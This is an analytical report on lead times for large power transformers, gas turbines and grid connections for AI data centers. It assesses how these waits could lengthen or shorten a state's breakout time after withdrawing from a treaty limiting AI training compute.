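# Power equipment and grid-connection waits in a rapid AI data-center buildup after treaty withdrawal

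## How an AI cluster gets its power, and why the wait matters to a treaty

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips, linked so that they can train or run an AI model as one machine. It needs the chips, a building with cooling, and a steady supply of electricity, often hundreds of megawatts. In much of the United States and Europe, electricity now takes the longest to get. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual construction time of a data center at 18 to 36 months and the time for grid work at 5 to 10 years. It also reports that some finished data centers could not connect to the grid.

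These waits matter for arms control as well as business. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train AI. A country that left such an agreement and built clusters quickly would need power for them, and other countries could react while it waited. A government that directs its own utilities and has spare power plants, most obviously China's, might wait less than an American company does.

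### From the power plant to the rack

Power plant generators produce electricity at 2,300 to 24,000 volts, according to *How Transmission Works* (2024), a fact sheet from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. A generator step-up transformer beside the plant raises this to 100,000 volts or more for transmission. Power equals voltage times current, so at ten times the voltage a line carries the same power with a tenth of the current. The heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so the loss falls to about a hundredth. Lower current also allows thinner, cheaper wires, according to *Energy Sustainability*, a set of University of Idaho course notes. But higher voltage needs more insulation, and the cost of insulation limits how high engineers can raise the voltage. The notes give 765,000 volts as the top of the range.

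Transmission lines carry power over long distances. They form a network, so if one line fails, the others can take up its load. Before a very large new user connects, the grid operator therefore has to check that the network could still meet the extra demand if part of it failed.

At the far end, the line enters a substation, where transformers bring the voltage back down to between 4,160 and 34,500 volts, according to PJM. Circuit breakers in the substation cut off faulty sections, and other devices meter the flow and keep the voltage steady. Most customers share a substation. Connecting directly to the high-voltage network is economical only for customers that use large amounts of energy, according to the CPUC, California's utilities regulator. A big AI data center is one of these customers. It needs large transformers and heavy switchgear (the equipment that connects and isolates circuits),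 and in some cases a new substation, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

The biggest of these units, at the plant and at the substation, are called large power transformers. They are custom-built and usually rated above 100 megavolt-amperes, a unit of capacity close to the megawatt.

On the site, smaller transformers lower the voltage again before the power reaches the halls. An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, uses batteries to bridge an outage until another source takes over. Power supplies then convert alternating current (AC) to direct current (DC), conventionally at 48 volts, and converters next to the chips reduce that to less than one volt. The CIGRE US National Committee (2025), the American branch of an international association of grid engineers, describes some sites with one central UPS and others with many small ones. It also describes both AC and DC supply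 to the servers.

The path ends at the rack, a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator. Nvidia's NVL72 GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that chips are packed closely because this lets them exchange data faster. By 2027 one rack could peak at the demand of 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 analysis *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Low voltage is a problem inside the rack too. A one-megawatt rack fed at 48 volts would draw about 20,000 amperes, as Song and colleagues calculate, which is one reason designers are moving to 800 volts. The data center's owner and its suppliers mostly control such changes. The waits of several years are further upstream, for large transformers, turbines and the grid connection.

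### How much power, and how long it takes to arrive

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips on more than 200 MW by December 2025, or a little over two kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a gigawatt, about the output of a typical nuclear plant, would run nearly half a million chips.

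Power figures for data centers differ in what they include. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, but a site must also power its cooling and cover electrical losses. Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of the chips by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other overhead, and on that basis estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. The record for IT power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that trend continues, the record will grow about fivefold in two years, which is less than the average time a large transformer now takes to arrive in North America, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

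Lead time is the time from a firm order to delivery, including the wait for a slot in the factory's schedule and the time to make the item. Time to power runs from the decision on a site to the day when electricity is available there at the scale the cluster needs. Published figures often cover a shorter period. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count from when a project has its major permits and a confirmed source of power to when the first chips run. They estimate that this takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the search for a site and the roughly one year that a 100 MW site takes to ramp up to full capacity. They also estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW American data center more than a doubling of electricity prices would.

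The critical path is the chain of tasks that sets a project's finishing date. Tasks that run in parallel take as long as the longest one, while the durations of tasks that must follow one another add up. In a hypothetical project, the halls take 24 months, the transformers 30 and a new transmission line 60. If all three start together, the cluster starts up in month 60, even if the halls are finished a year early. If the developer installs gas turbines on the site and doesn't need the line at first, the cluster can start up in month 30, provided that the turbines arrive by then, and large ones also have long backlogs. The transformers would then set the date, so building the line faster would not bring it forward. The effect of a five-year delay to one component therefore depends on what else is late and whether the project can do without that component.

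### A state that leaves the treaty

No agreement to cap AI training is in force, but drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a level several 2025 models exceeded, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Groups of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (16 "H100-equivalents", worth about $500,000 in 2025) could operate only in monitored facilities, and inspectors would track new chips as factories made them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap on training and expects such a treaty to contain a withdrawal clause, as many treaties do.

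Suppose a party uses the withdrawal clause, or simply announces that it is leaving, then converts its declared chip factories to AI chips and runs them at full capacity. Monitoring can reveal this but do little to stop it. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones, for which they rely on export controls, sanctions and, in the last resort, action to disrupt the project. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, raises special concern about a similar case, in which a country joins, builds up an AI chip supply chain as a member and then withdraws. To use the new chips, the state has to house and power them.

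Breakout time is the time a state needs, once it stops complying, to reach the capability the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft treaty may leave this time too short because it lets existing chips keep running. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if the parties scrapped those chips and the factories that make them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists ways of lengthening breakout times among its open questions. It also warns that breakout could be very fast, even with little computing power, if AI systems that can automate AI research already exist. In that case, waits for power would do less to slow a state down.

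Waiting for power can delay only part of a breakout. Data centers that did permitted work under the treaty are already connected, and the departing state can switch them to forbidden training immediately. It can also replace their old chips with new ones that do more computing per megawatt. Only capacity that needs more power than those connections supply has to wait for new or larger ones.

### The claim and its four premises

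Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has enough spare power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. That judgment could support the claim that a state-directed economy could leave a treaty and avoid the waits that delay American and European projects, but the claim holds only if four things are true.

1. The waits are mostly queues, not work. A buyer who moves to the head of a queue saves time at the expense of everyone behind. Nobody can save time in that way on winding a transformer's coils or putting up pylons. If a three-year wait contains eight months of work, a favoured customer might wait eight months; if it contains thirty, favour is worth little.

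2. The spare generation can be delivered to the sites. A half-idle power plant helps only if existing lines and substations can bring its output to the cluster at the hours when the cluster needs it. Spare generation that passes this test is deliverable capacity. Grid operators usually calculate the room for a new user as what the local lines and substations can carry without overheating, minus what they have already promised to others, as Song and colleagues describe. A country can thus have a large surplus of generation and no room at a given substation.

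3. A government can put its clusters first for equipment and connections. Officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to favour AI projects, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues credit this with faster additions of power infrastructure there. Their own estimates suggest some caution, since the Emirates come out only two months ahead of the United States. The figures are rough, and the American one assumes a friendly state such as Texas and some use of on-site gas. Even so, authority over the utilities has not brought the total down to a few months.

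4. Power then no longer sets the finishing date. It is not enough for power to come sooner than it does in Virginia or Frankfurt. It has to be ready by the time the chips and the halls are.

Premise 4 could also be true, regardless of queues or spare plants, because chips take longer to obtain than power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that China made between 1 and 4 percent as much AI computing hardware as the United States in 2025, and a country with so few chips will not soon run short of electricity for them. But this is weak evidence about the treaty case, in which the state has just switched whole factories to making AI chips and may have many more to power.

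A government could also prepare before it withdrew. The draft by Scher and colleagues mainly restricts chips, training runs and research, so a state that planned to leave could order transformers and build substations while still complying with the treaty, and describe them as ordinary grid investment. Its time to power, counted from the day of withdrawal, might then be close to zero, even if every lead time were as long as in the West. Other governments might notice the construction but would have to guess its purpose.

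If the premises fail and new clusters wait two or three years for power, the other parties have that long to bargain, impose sanctions or restart their own programmes. If the premises hold, those parties have only as long as it takes to obtain chips and construct buildings, and construction can be fast. Finke cites about four months for the fastest frontier data center so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site, and bases a proposed notice period on such figures.

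*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that holds only while each country has time to answer a secret advance by the other. In its example, a lagging country would need 12 months to catch the halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later, because installed computing power keeps growing during the pause. Below 6.89 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative, and the model covers secret cheating rather than open withdrawal. It also treats chips, data centers and electricity as a single quantity that doubles every six months, so it cannot show which of them would arrive last. But if real margins are anywhere near six or seven months, a year's wait for a substation is longer than the whole margin.

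The same wait can also work against the countries that respond to a withdrawal. If they respond by building their own clusters, they will need transformers and grid connections too, and American developers would be ordering them in a market where waits are already long. If the withdrawing country could skip the queue and the responding countries could not, the responding countries would have to subtract the time they need to get power from the time they had left to respond.

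## Large power transformers: what the wait consists of

A transformer has two copper coils around a shared steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the second coil. The ratio of turns in the two coils sets the output voltage, so ten input turns for each output turn reduce 345,000 volts to 34,500. A large transformer is hard to make quickly because it weighs between about 100 and 400 tons when finished and seldom repeats an earlier design. Manufacturers build only about 1.3 transformers for each design, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014).

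### How a factory makes one

A utility normally takes bids only from manufacturers it has approved. Approving a new one involves audits of its production and quality control and can take several years. All of this happens before the firm order, so lead times don't include it.

After the order, engineers design the transformer, weighing the price of copper, steel and oil against electrical losses, labour, the limits of the plant and the size of load that can be transported to the site. Workers then build the core by stacking thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon steel whose crystals are aligned so that it magnetises easily in one direction. They also wind insulated copper conductor into coils and fit these around the core.

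The core and coils then have to dry, because moisture weakens the insulation. The steel tank must be ready before the drying ends, or the coils will take up moisture again. Final assembly needs a very clean hall, since even a little dust can harm performance. There, workers add the bushings, insulated connectors that carry the high-voltage conductors through the tank wall. Many units also get a tap changer, a switch that adjusts the voltage ratio. Oil in the tank insulates and cools the coils. Technicians then test the voltage ratio, the power rating and the impedance (how strongly the unit opposes alternating current).

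The Department of Energy puts manufacture at more than six months, and most of the steps have to follow one another.

Before shipping, crews drain the oil and remove the radiators and bushings. Railways normally carry loads of up to about 100 tons, so many large transformers travel on Schnabel cars, which are built for extremely heavy loads. The department counted about 30 of these in North America. Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* reports that the United States has only about 10 suitable railcars and that transport can add months to a project. At the site, another crew refits the parts and refills the oil before the unit can go into service.

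### From one year to two and a half

Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, puts the typical wait before the pandemic at 7 to 14 months, and at 12 to 14 for large custom units. Most of the averages since then come from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*, by the firm's analysts Chopra and Boucher, gives averages of about 50 weeks for 2021 and 120 for 2024. The average was already 120 to 130 weeks in the last quarter of 2023, according to Power Magazine.

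Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reports that the average wait for power transformers fell from 138 weeks in the first quarter of 2025 to 128 in the second. The wait for generator step-up transformers fell from 148 weeks to 143, or 144 in some accounts of the same survey. Demand for step-up units had grown by 274 percent since 2019, largely because each new solar or wind farm needs one. The survey groups transformers by type, not size, so the 128-week average includes units well below 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA).

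Waits seem to have changed little in 2026. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), published in November, still gives an average of 2.5 years, which is 128 weeks rounded. That may not be a new measurement, since the law firm Foley & Lardner was also still citing the 2025 survey in 2026. Separate figures from the research firm Rystad Energy show waits in Europe and North America of more than 12 months for units above 20 MVA and more than 24 months for units of 100 MVA or more. Power Peak Digest reports that these waits have largely stopped growing over the past year. Wood Mackenzie's 2026 report on data-center equipment gives 18 to 36 months for critical components in general, according to the American Public Power Association.

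The much longer waits in some headlines are extremes. The four-year figure in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* (May 2026) comes from PwC analysts, who gave it as the upper limit for high-capacity units. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), by NIAC, an advisory council to the US government, reported waits of two to four years and one American factory that quoted five. Rystad has found waits of three to six years in some cases. Fayyaz gives four to five years as the current range for large units in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with Rystad's two to three years for Europe and North America.

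Chopra and Boucher report lead times of 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers, so one customer might wait a year and a half and another four years. Differences in design could explain some of that gap, but probably not all two and a half years of it.

### How much of the wait is queue

If a transformer once took at most 14 months (about 61 weeks) from order to delivery, the work itself must fit into that time. The other 67 weeks of a 128-week wait, or 52 percent, would then be spent in the queue. For step-up units, the same calculation gives 82 weeks in the queue out of 143, or 57 percent. The real share could be higher, because the old 14 months probably included some waiting too.

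Fourteen months was not a firm ceiling, though. In 2010 the average lead time was 5 to 12 months from American factories and 6 to 16 months from foreign ones, according to the Department of Energy. The result depends on which figure stands for the work:

| Time allowed for the work | Work, in weeks | Queue, in weeks | Queue as a share of 128 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (the department's minimum for manufacture) | 26 | 102 | 80% |
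| 12 months (today's average for large units in Asia-Pacific) | 52 | 76 | 59% |
| 14 months (top of the pre-pandemic range) | 61 | 67 | 52% |
| 16 months (slowest foreign average in 2010) | 70 | 58 | 45% |

The estimate of about half is therefore cautious. It assumes that the work takes no longer than it used to, but a shortage of trained staff may have slowed it somewhat.

The queue for a transformer also includes time spent waiting for parts. In 2014 the Department of Energy reported lead times of up to five months for high-voltage bushings. They now run to two years, according to Bahadir Basdere, who heads the bushing maker Trench Group, in Power Magazine's *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (2026). If five months was once enough, most of those two years must also be spent waiting behind other orders. A government that moves its order to the front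 of the queue at the transformer factory therefore gains little unless it does the same at the bushing factory, and perhaps at the factory that makes the tap changers.

Other evidence besides this arithmetic points to a large queue. Fayyaz reports that buyers in Asia-Pacific get large transformers in about 12 months on average, even though factories there also have to wind, dry and test them. American waits have also risen with demand before, in what the Department of Energy described as a cyclical market where they could reach 18 to 24 months. The wait for the smaller distribution transformers that serve local networks fell from more than 100 weeks in 2023 to 30 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to Cuthrell (2025), in *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*. A wait that consisted mostly of manufacturing work couldn't fall that far in two years. However,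 distribution transformers are made in larger volumes and to more standard designs, so the queue for large ones may clear more slowly.

Patrick Tarver, a broker at Bolt Electrical, argues that buyers create much of the wait themselves. He says in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* that "there is not a shortage", and offers to deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the engineering drawings, a period that excludes the initial design. He blames utilities' rules and vendor lists for keeping suppliers like him out. Tarver earns a commission on such sales, and the magazine says that his account is difficult to validate and that utilities have legitimate reasons for some of their requirements.

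His claim does fit one of Fayyaz's figures, that factories for large transformers run at about 70 percent of capacity worldwide. Fayyaz takes this to mean the factories have little room for a surge in orders. It could also mean that some plants are partly idle because they lack bushings or staff, or because American utilities have not approved them. A government willing to waive its utilities' approval rules could use the unapproved plants, but more transformers might fail later.

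### What keeps output from rising

Grain-oriented steel is the most critical input for manufacturers, and the United States has only one producer. Prices have roughly doubled since January 2020, according to Chopra and Boucher, and new production lines take years to commission. Wood Mackenzie reports that copper wire of the right specification for windings is also scarce.

Manufacturers also struggle to find workers with the expertise to make copper windings, according to Cuthrell, and they told Wood Mackenzie that labour was a main barrier to higher output. To expand, a plant needs heavy cranes, floor space, and drying and testing equipment as well as workers. Every large unit has to pass its tests individually, so a full test bay would hold up finished transformers however fast the winders worked.

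New factories can open fairly quickly but take longer to make their full range of products. Trench built a bushing plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, in just over 15 months from the investment decision, and opened it in July 2026. In its first year the plant makes only bushings rated below 230,000 volts. It is due to extend its range to 550,000 volts in 2027 and ship its first 765,000-volt bushings in early 2028. Of the transformer factories under construction, Siemens Energy's in Charlotte should start production in early 2027 and Hitachi Energy's in Virginia should be running by 2028. A state that began building such plants on the day it left a treaty would get little from them for the first year and a half.

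The companies had reasons not to build sooner. A transformer factory can take decades to break even, and a manufacturer with full order books and high margins gains little by expanding, as Chopra and Boucher point out. Cuts in American support for clean energy have since lowered forecast demand for step-up units, and Wood Mackenzie warns that this could discourage investment.

Even so, companies have announced nearly $1.8 billion of investment in transformer production for the North American market since 2023. Cuthrell reports Wood Mackenzie's forecast that, as a result, the US shortfall in power transformers will shrink from 30 percent of demand in 2025 to 5 percent in 2030, and the shortfall in step-up units from 47 to 14 percent. The consultancy's own report a month later puts the 2025 gaps at 39 and 100 percent of supply. These equal 28 and 50 percent of demand, so the two sets of figures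 nearly agree.

### Why imports matter

The United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers. In 2010 its six factories met about 15 percent of national demand for units of 60 MVA and above, according to the Department of Energy. Four new or expanded plants opened over the next three years, yet the domestic share has hardly grown. Electrical Contractor's *Investment by Grid Equipment Makers Could Ease Shortage* cites a Rystad analyst who calls the United States the world's largest importer of power transformers. The country buys mainly from Mexico, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Europe.

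American factories also depend on imports for more than 75 percent of their cores and laminations (the cut steel sheets), according to a Commerce Department investigation summarised in the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Releases Electrical Transformers Section 232 National Security Report* (2021). Tariffs have increased this dependence, because the United States taxes imported electrical steel but exempts finished cores from Canada and Mexico that meet the terms of the three countries' trade agreement. Manufacturers therefore buy the cores, and Cuthrell reports that monthly imports of them grew from $10 million in 2018 to more than $40 million in 2025.

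In responding to a treaty withdrawal, the US government could order a transformer factory in Georgia to serve an AI campus first. It could not give that order to a factory in Mexico or South Korea, where it would have to outbid other customers or persuade the local government. Asia has the shortest waits, but the US could not easily turn to factories there because, as Fayyaz notes, Chinese and Indian demand absorbs much of what they make. US rules also restrict Chinese-linked equipment in projects that rely on federal incentives.

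A hostile supplier could make the waits longer. The Climate Leadership Council warns that China could cut off materials that transformer makers in third countries need. It cites China's 2025 export controls on rare-earth magnets, after which shipments to the United States fell sharply. China makes large transformers itself, so it would be less vulnerable to similar controls by other countries.

### What a one-gigawatt campus needs

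Suppose a campus draws 1,000 megawatts of useful power from the grid. Its transformers have to carry more than that, because part of the alternating current does no work. If useful power is 95 percent of the total, the campus needs about 1,050 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of transformer capacity.

A typical 300 MVA transformer weighs 170 to 185 tons. Four can carry the campus's load, and a fifth lets it run at full power when one fails. Five are enough if they bring the voltage down to distribution level in one step.

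Many sites would step the voltage down twice, for example from 230,000 volts to 115,000 and then to 34,500. With 100 MVA units, the second step takes 11 transformers, or 12 with a spare, for a total of 17 large units across both steps. An owner who wanted two of everything would buy 30, eight for the first step and 22 for the second. The order's combined rating is therefore between 1.5 and 4.6 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, or thousands of MVA).

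Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* forecasts that factories will add nearly 200 GVA of annual transformer production capacity in 2026. One campus would take about 1 to 2 percent of that new capacity, and a smaller share of total output. Its share of the largest transformers would be higher, because only a limited number of factories can build them, but still modest.

A campus with its own power plant would also need about five 300 MVA step-up transformers. Wood Mackenzie estimates that US demand for step-up transformers in 2025 was twice the supply, a shortfall of 736 units. Supply was therefore about 740 units of all sizes, and the campus would take less than 1 percent of it.

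Orders this small can move to the front without delaying others much. If a campus takes 2 percent of a group of factories' yearly output, the factories spend about one week on its transformers, and every customer behind it waits a week longer. The campus itself waits perhaps 61 weeks instead of 128. Twenty such campuses would take 40 percent of a year's output and delay everyone else by about 21 weeks. If only domestic factories obeyed a government's priority order, the same campuses would take a larger share of a smaller output, and the delay would grow in proportion. Some of the delayed customers would be power plants waiting for step-up transformers, so a government that gave its data centers priority too freely could delay the electricity meant for them.

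Factories build almost every large power transformer to order, so even a favoured buyer usually can't take the next one off the line, because it is built to another customer's voltages and dimensions. The buyer has to wait for one built to its own design, or plan the campus around transformers that someone else ordered. A state that built many identical campuses could reuse one design and save some of the engineering time.

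Private companies can already buy a place near the front of the queue. ESS News reports that some developers pay a premium for production slots before choosing a site. Meta has an agreement with Trench that reserves bushing capacity for its data centers. The richest American developers therefore probably wait less than the 128-week average. A state that could command its factories would still have an advantage over them, but it would be smaller than the gap between 128 weeks and 61.

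## Gas turbines: backlogs, reserved slots and the limits of production

Where the grid has too little spare electricity, or can't deliver it in time, the developer of an AI campus needs a new power plant, often one that burns gas. Some manufacturers now quote waits of five years or more for a large gas turbine, about twice the average for a large transformer.

### Large turbines, small turbines and their buyers

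A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and lets the hot exhaust expand through rows of blades. The blades turn a shaft, which drives the compressor and a generator. Engineers design heavy-duty turbines for power plants and adapt aeroderivative turbines from aircraft engines. GE Vernova (2025), the largest American manufacturer, told investors that its smallest aeroderivative units produce about 35 MW and its smallest heavy-duty units 60 to 90 MW. Its largest machines, the HA class, produce several hundred megawatts each.

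A gas turbine running alone loses much of its heat through the exhaust. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to boil water and drive a steam turbine, which generates roughly 50% more electricity from the same gas. The plant takes longer to build because of the extra equipment.

Data centers need power at all hours, and an on-site gas plant can supply it before a grid connection exists if a pipeline reaches the site. Siemens Energy, GE Vernova's German competitor, finds that customers will pay extra for early delivery and currently care more about speed than efficiency, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). GE Vernova has therefore found eager buyers for an older 90 MW model, which burns more gas per unit of electricity but which its French factory can make in larger numbers without new investment. In its July call with investors,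 GE Vernova (2026) described customers who install aeroderivative units first and run on them until their heavy-duty turbines are ready.

Data centers are still a minority of the market, accounting for about 20 percent of the capacity GE Vernova has under contract. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, including 70 to 80 GW to meet demand outside data centers, such as from countries replacing coal plants. Even without AI, annual demand would be more than double the 30 GW typical of the decade before the pandemic.

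### What a slot reservation commits the buyer to

With a slot reservation, a customer pays for a future place in the production schedule before placing a firm order. *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030* (Root) gives the example of Maxim Power, a Canadian electricity producer. In February 2026, Maxim reserved a slot with GE Vernova for one HA-class turbine and its generator. Maxim owed a nonrefundable deposit that year, and the two companies left the price to be set later.

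The customer can then arrange the rest of the plant. GE Vernova doesn't book an order until the project has a firm schedule, a pipeline and a construction company. Siemens Energy aims to convert its reservations into orders within 6 to 12 months on average.

A backlog that includes reservations is less certain to become sales than one of firm orders, because some of the projects behind the reservations may never get a pipeline, a builder or an acceptable price. A customer who gives up a reservation loses only the deposit. A developer could also reserve slots with two manufacturers and keep only one, so both backlogs would include the same plant. But a reserved slot is as unavailable to other buyers as a sold one until its holder gives it up.

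Most of the recent growth in GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog began as reservations. The company started the second quarter of 2026 with 44 GW of orders and 56 GW of reservations, and ended it with 53 GW of orders and 63 GW of reservations. During the quarter, customers converted 10 GW of reservations into orders and the company shipped 3 GW, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Customers must therefore have made about 17 GW of new reservations and placed only about 2 GW of orders without reserving first.

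Press reports often blur the distinction between firm orders and reservations. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, describes GE Vernova's entire 116 GW as orders and compares it with 69 GW at Siemens Energy. The Siemens Energy figure appears to exclude reservations, since the company expected orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September. On firm orders alone, Siemens Energy is ahead, with 69 GW to GE Vernova's 53 GW. For Mitsubishi, the third large manufacturer, Jaffe gives a backlog of 35 GW of large turbines in one place and 32 GW in another.

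GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 GW under contract at the end of September and raised its year-end forecast from 125 GW to at least 130 GW. The total grew by 6 GW in the third quarter, down from 16 GW in the second, partly because shipments sped up.

### Working through the queue

GE Vernova made about 3 GW of turbines a quarter until mid-2026, then planned to move to 5 GW, or 20 GW a year. It plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The table assumes 27 GW for 2029, halfway between the 2028 and 2030 plans, and 30 GW again in 2031. It shows how much of the capacity under contract at the end of June 2026 would remain at the end of each period if nobody cancelled.

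| Period | Output, GW | Left of all 116 GW | Left of the 53 GW of firm orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 | 106 | 43 |
| 2027 | 20 | 86 | 23 |
| 2028 | 24 | 62 | 0 (cleared in December) |
| 2029 | 27 | 35 | – |
| 2030 | 30 | 5 | – |
| 2031 | 30 | 0 (cleared in February) | – |

A customer who joined the queue in July 2026 would thus wait four years and eight months, until about March 2031, for a turbine. The same calculation gives July 2031 starting from the 122 GW at the end of September, and December 2031 starting from the 130 GW at the end of December. A buyer who waited those six months to join the queue would get the turbine almost ten months later.

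How long the queue lasts depends on how many reservations lapse and whether the factories expand on time. If a quarter of the reservations lapsed, the queue would be about six months shorter. If all of them did, it would clear in December 2028. If output stayed at 20 GW a year, the queue would last until spring 2032.

An AI treaty could also shorten the queue by removing demand for new data centers. But data centers account for only about 23 of the 116 GW in GE Vernova's queue, and removing all of that would shorten the wait by about nine months. Countries that later had to respond to a withdrawal would still be behind utilities and foreign governments.

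The company's delivery dates agree fairly well with this arithmetic. In July it expected to end 2026 with 125 GW under contract, almost nothing left to sell for 2030 and more than half of 2031 sold. By the same calculation, delivering 125 GW would take until about 80 percent of the way through 2031.

In spring 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said its gas turbines were largely sold out for 2026 and 2027 and that 2028 was filling up, according to Fortune. By December the company had sold out through 2028. *GE Vernova expects 80 GW of gas turbine contracts by year's end* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reported that less than 10 percent of 2029 was left, though the company's transcript gives about 10 GW, a much larger share. In January 2026 Strazik expected orders and reservations to reach 100 GW by the end of the year. They reached that level by the end of March, according to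 *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows* (Levin, 2026).

Siemens Energy's dates are harder to reconcile. In August its chief executive, Christian Bruch, gave a wait of about three years, which would mean delivery in 2029. In April one of its American sales executives said the company was sold out and filling orders for 2030 and 2031 (Womack, 2026, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*). At this year's output of 15 to 16 GW, the company's 69 GW of orders would take about four and a half years to fill, which is closer to the sales executive's dates. Bruch may have been averaging over all sizes, including the medium-sized turbines for which the company has expanded capacity most. Some customers may also have asked for late delivery, leaving earlier slots open.

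Mitsubishi quotes the longest waits. Javier Cavada, who runs its power business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said lead times had grown from two years just after the pandemic to five years or more. The company is now signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

### How much of the wait a favoured buyer could avoid

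If two years were once enough to deliver a gas turbine, at least three of the five years it takes today, or 60 percent, are spent in the queue. That share is slightly larger than the cautious estimate for transformers.

A favoured buyer might do better still, because turbines are more standard than transformers. GE Vernova has made more than 1,000 of its 90 MW model. In late 2025 it was negotiating with large technology companies over blocks of turbines for 2031 to 2035, with the sites and operators to be settled later. If buyers can reserve turbines before choosing sites, a government could probably redirect a nearly finished turbine from its customer's planned site to another. The turbine would still have to match the local grid's frequency, which is 60 hertz in the United States and 50 hertz in most of Europe and Asia.

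But each campus takes up more of the queue. One gigawatt is 5 percent of GE Vernova's current yearly output, so moving a one-gigawatt campus to the front would delay everyone behind it by two to three weeks. Twenty such campuses would take a year's production. Many of the delayed customers would be abroad, since the company has buyers in 26 countries, and Taiwan alone has more than 10 GW of its large turbines running or on the way.

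The United States has more control over gas turbines than over transformers, most of which it imports. GE Vernova's main turbine factory is in Greenville, South Carolina, where the government could enforce a priority order directly.

### What limits production

The hardest parts to make are in the hot section, just behind the combustion chamber, where the gas is hotter than the melting point of the blades. Foundries cast these blades from nickel alloys, with fine channels inside for cooling air. Heavy presses forge the shaft and the discs that hold the blades. Few companies can make these castings or forgings to the necessary standard.

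GE Vernova expects to have installed about 400 new machines in its gas turbine factories by the end of 2026. But it doesn't expect to produce 24 GW of turbines a year until 2028, because its suppliers need until 2027 to deliver enough castings and forgings for that rate. Cavada also attributes the limit on production to the capacity of the whole supply chain, not to a lack of money or demand. If a government gave a turbine factory more machines, it would get few extra turbines unless it had also expanded the foundries and forges at least a year earlier.

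New workers also need time to train. GE Vernova began hiring about a year before it raised output so that recruits could work beside experienced staff. A new labour contract lets it schedule normal shifts on weekends. In December 2025, Strazik doubted that the gas business could gain much more from extra shifts, so running the factory around the clock in an emergency might add less output than expected.

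Aircraft engines need the same kinds of castings, partly from the same foundries. In its third-quarter 2025 results, GE Aerospace (2025) reported that supplies from its most important suppliers had risen by more than 35 percent in a year. Deliveries of its LEAP engine, used on short-haul airliners, rose by 40 percent. This growth suggests that suppliers can expand, and it doesn't prove that power turbines went short. But a turbine manufacturer that wants more castings has to compete with a jet-engine maker whose own orders are growing fast.

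Overhauls of turbines already in service will also use parts that could go into new ones. A large turbine that runs continuously needs a major overhaul about every four years. GE Vernova has about 130 HA turbines running and 325 installed or under contract, so it expects overhauls to take up part of its new capacity by the mid-2030s. A government in a hurry could divert those parts to new turbines and accept more breakdowns at existing plants.

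Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to expand slowly. They had too much capacity for much of the past decade, and scarcity is now very profitable. GE Vernova priced its orders in the first half of 2026 more than 20 percent above those of late 2025. Siemens Energy more than doubled its profit margin to 12.4 percent in the year to September, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). Jaffe cites a BNP Paribas analyst who thinks GE Vernova will carry out its 30 GW plan only if enough future orders become firm. Mitsubishi is doubling its capacity from the 2024 level, but its finance chief said it was not immediately seeking twice as many orders.

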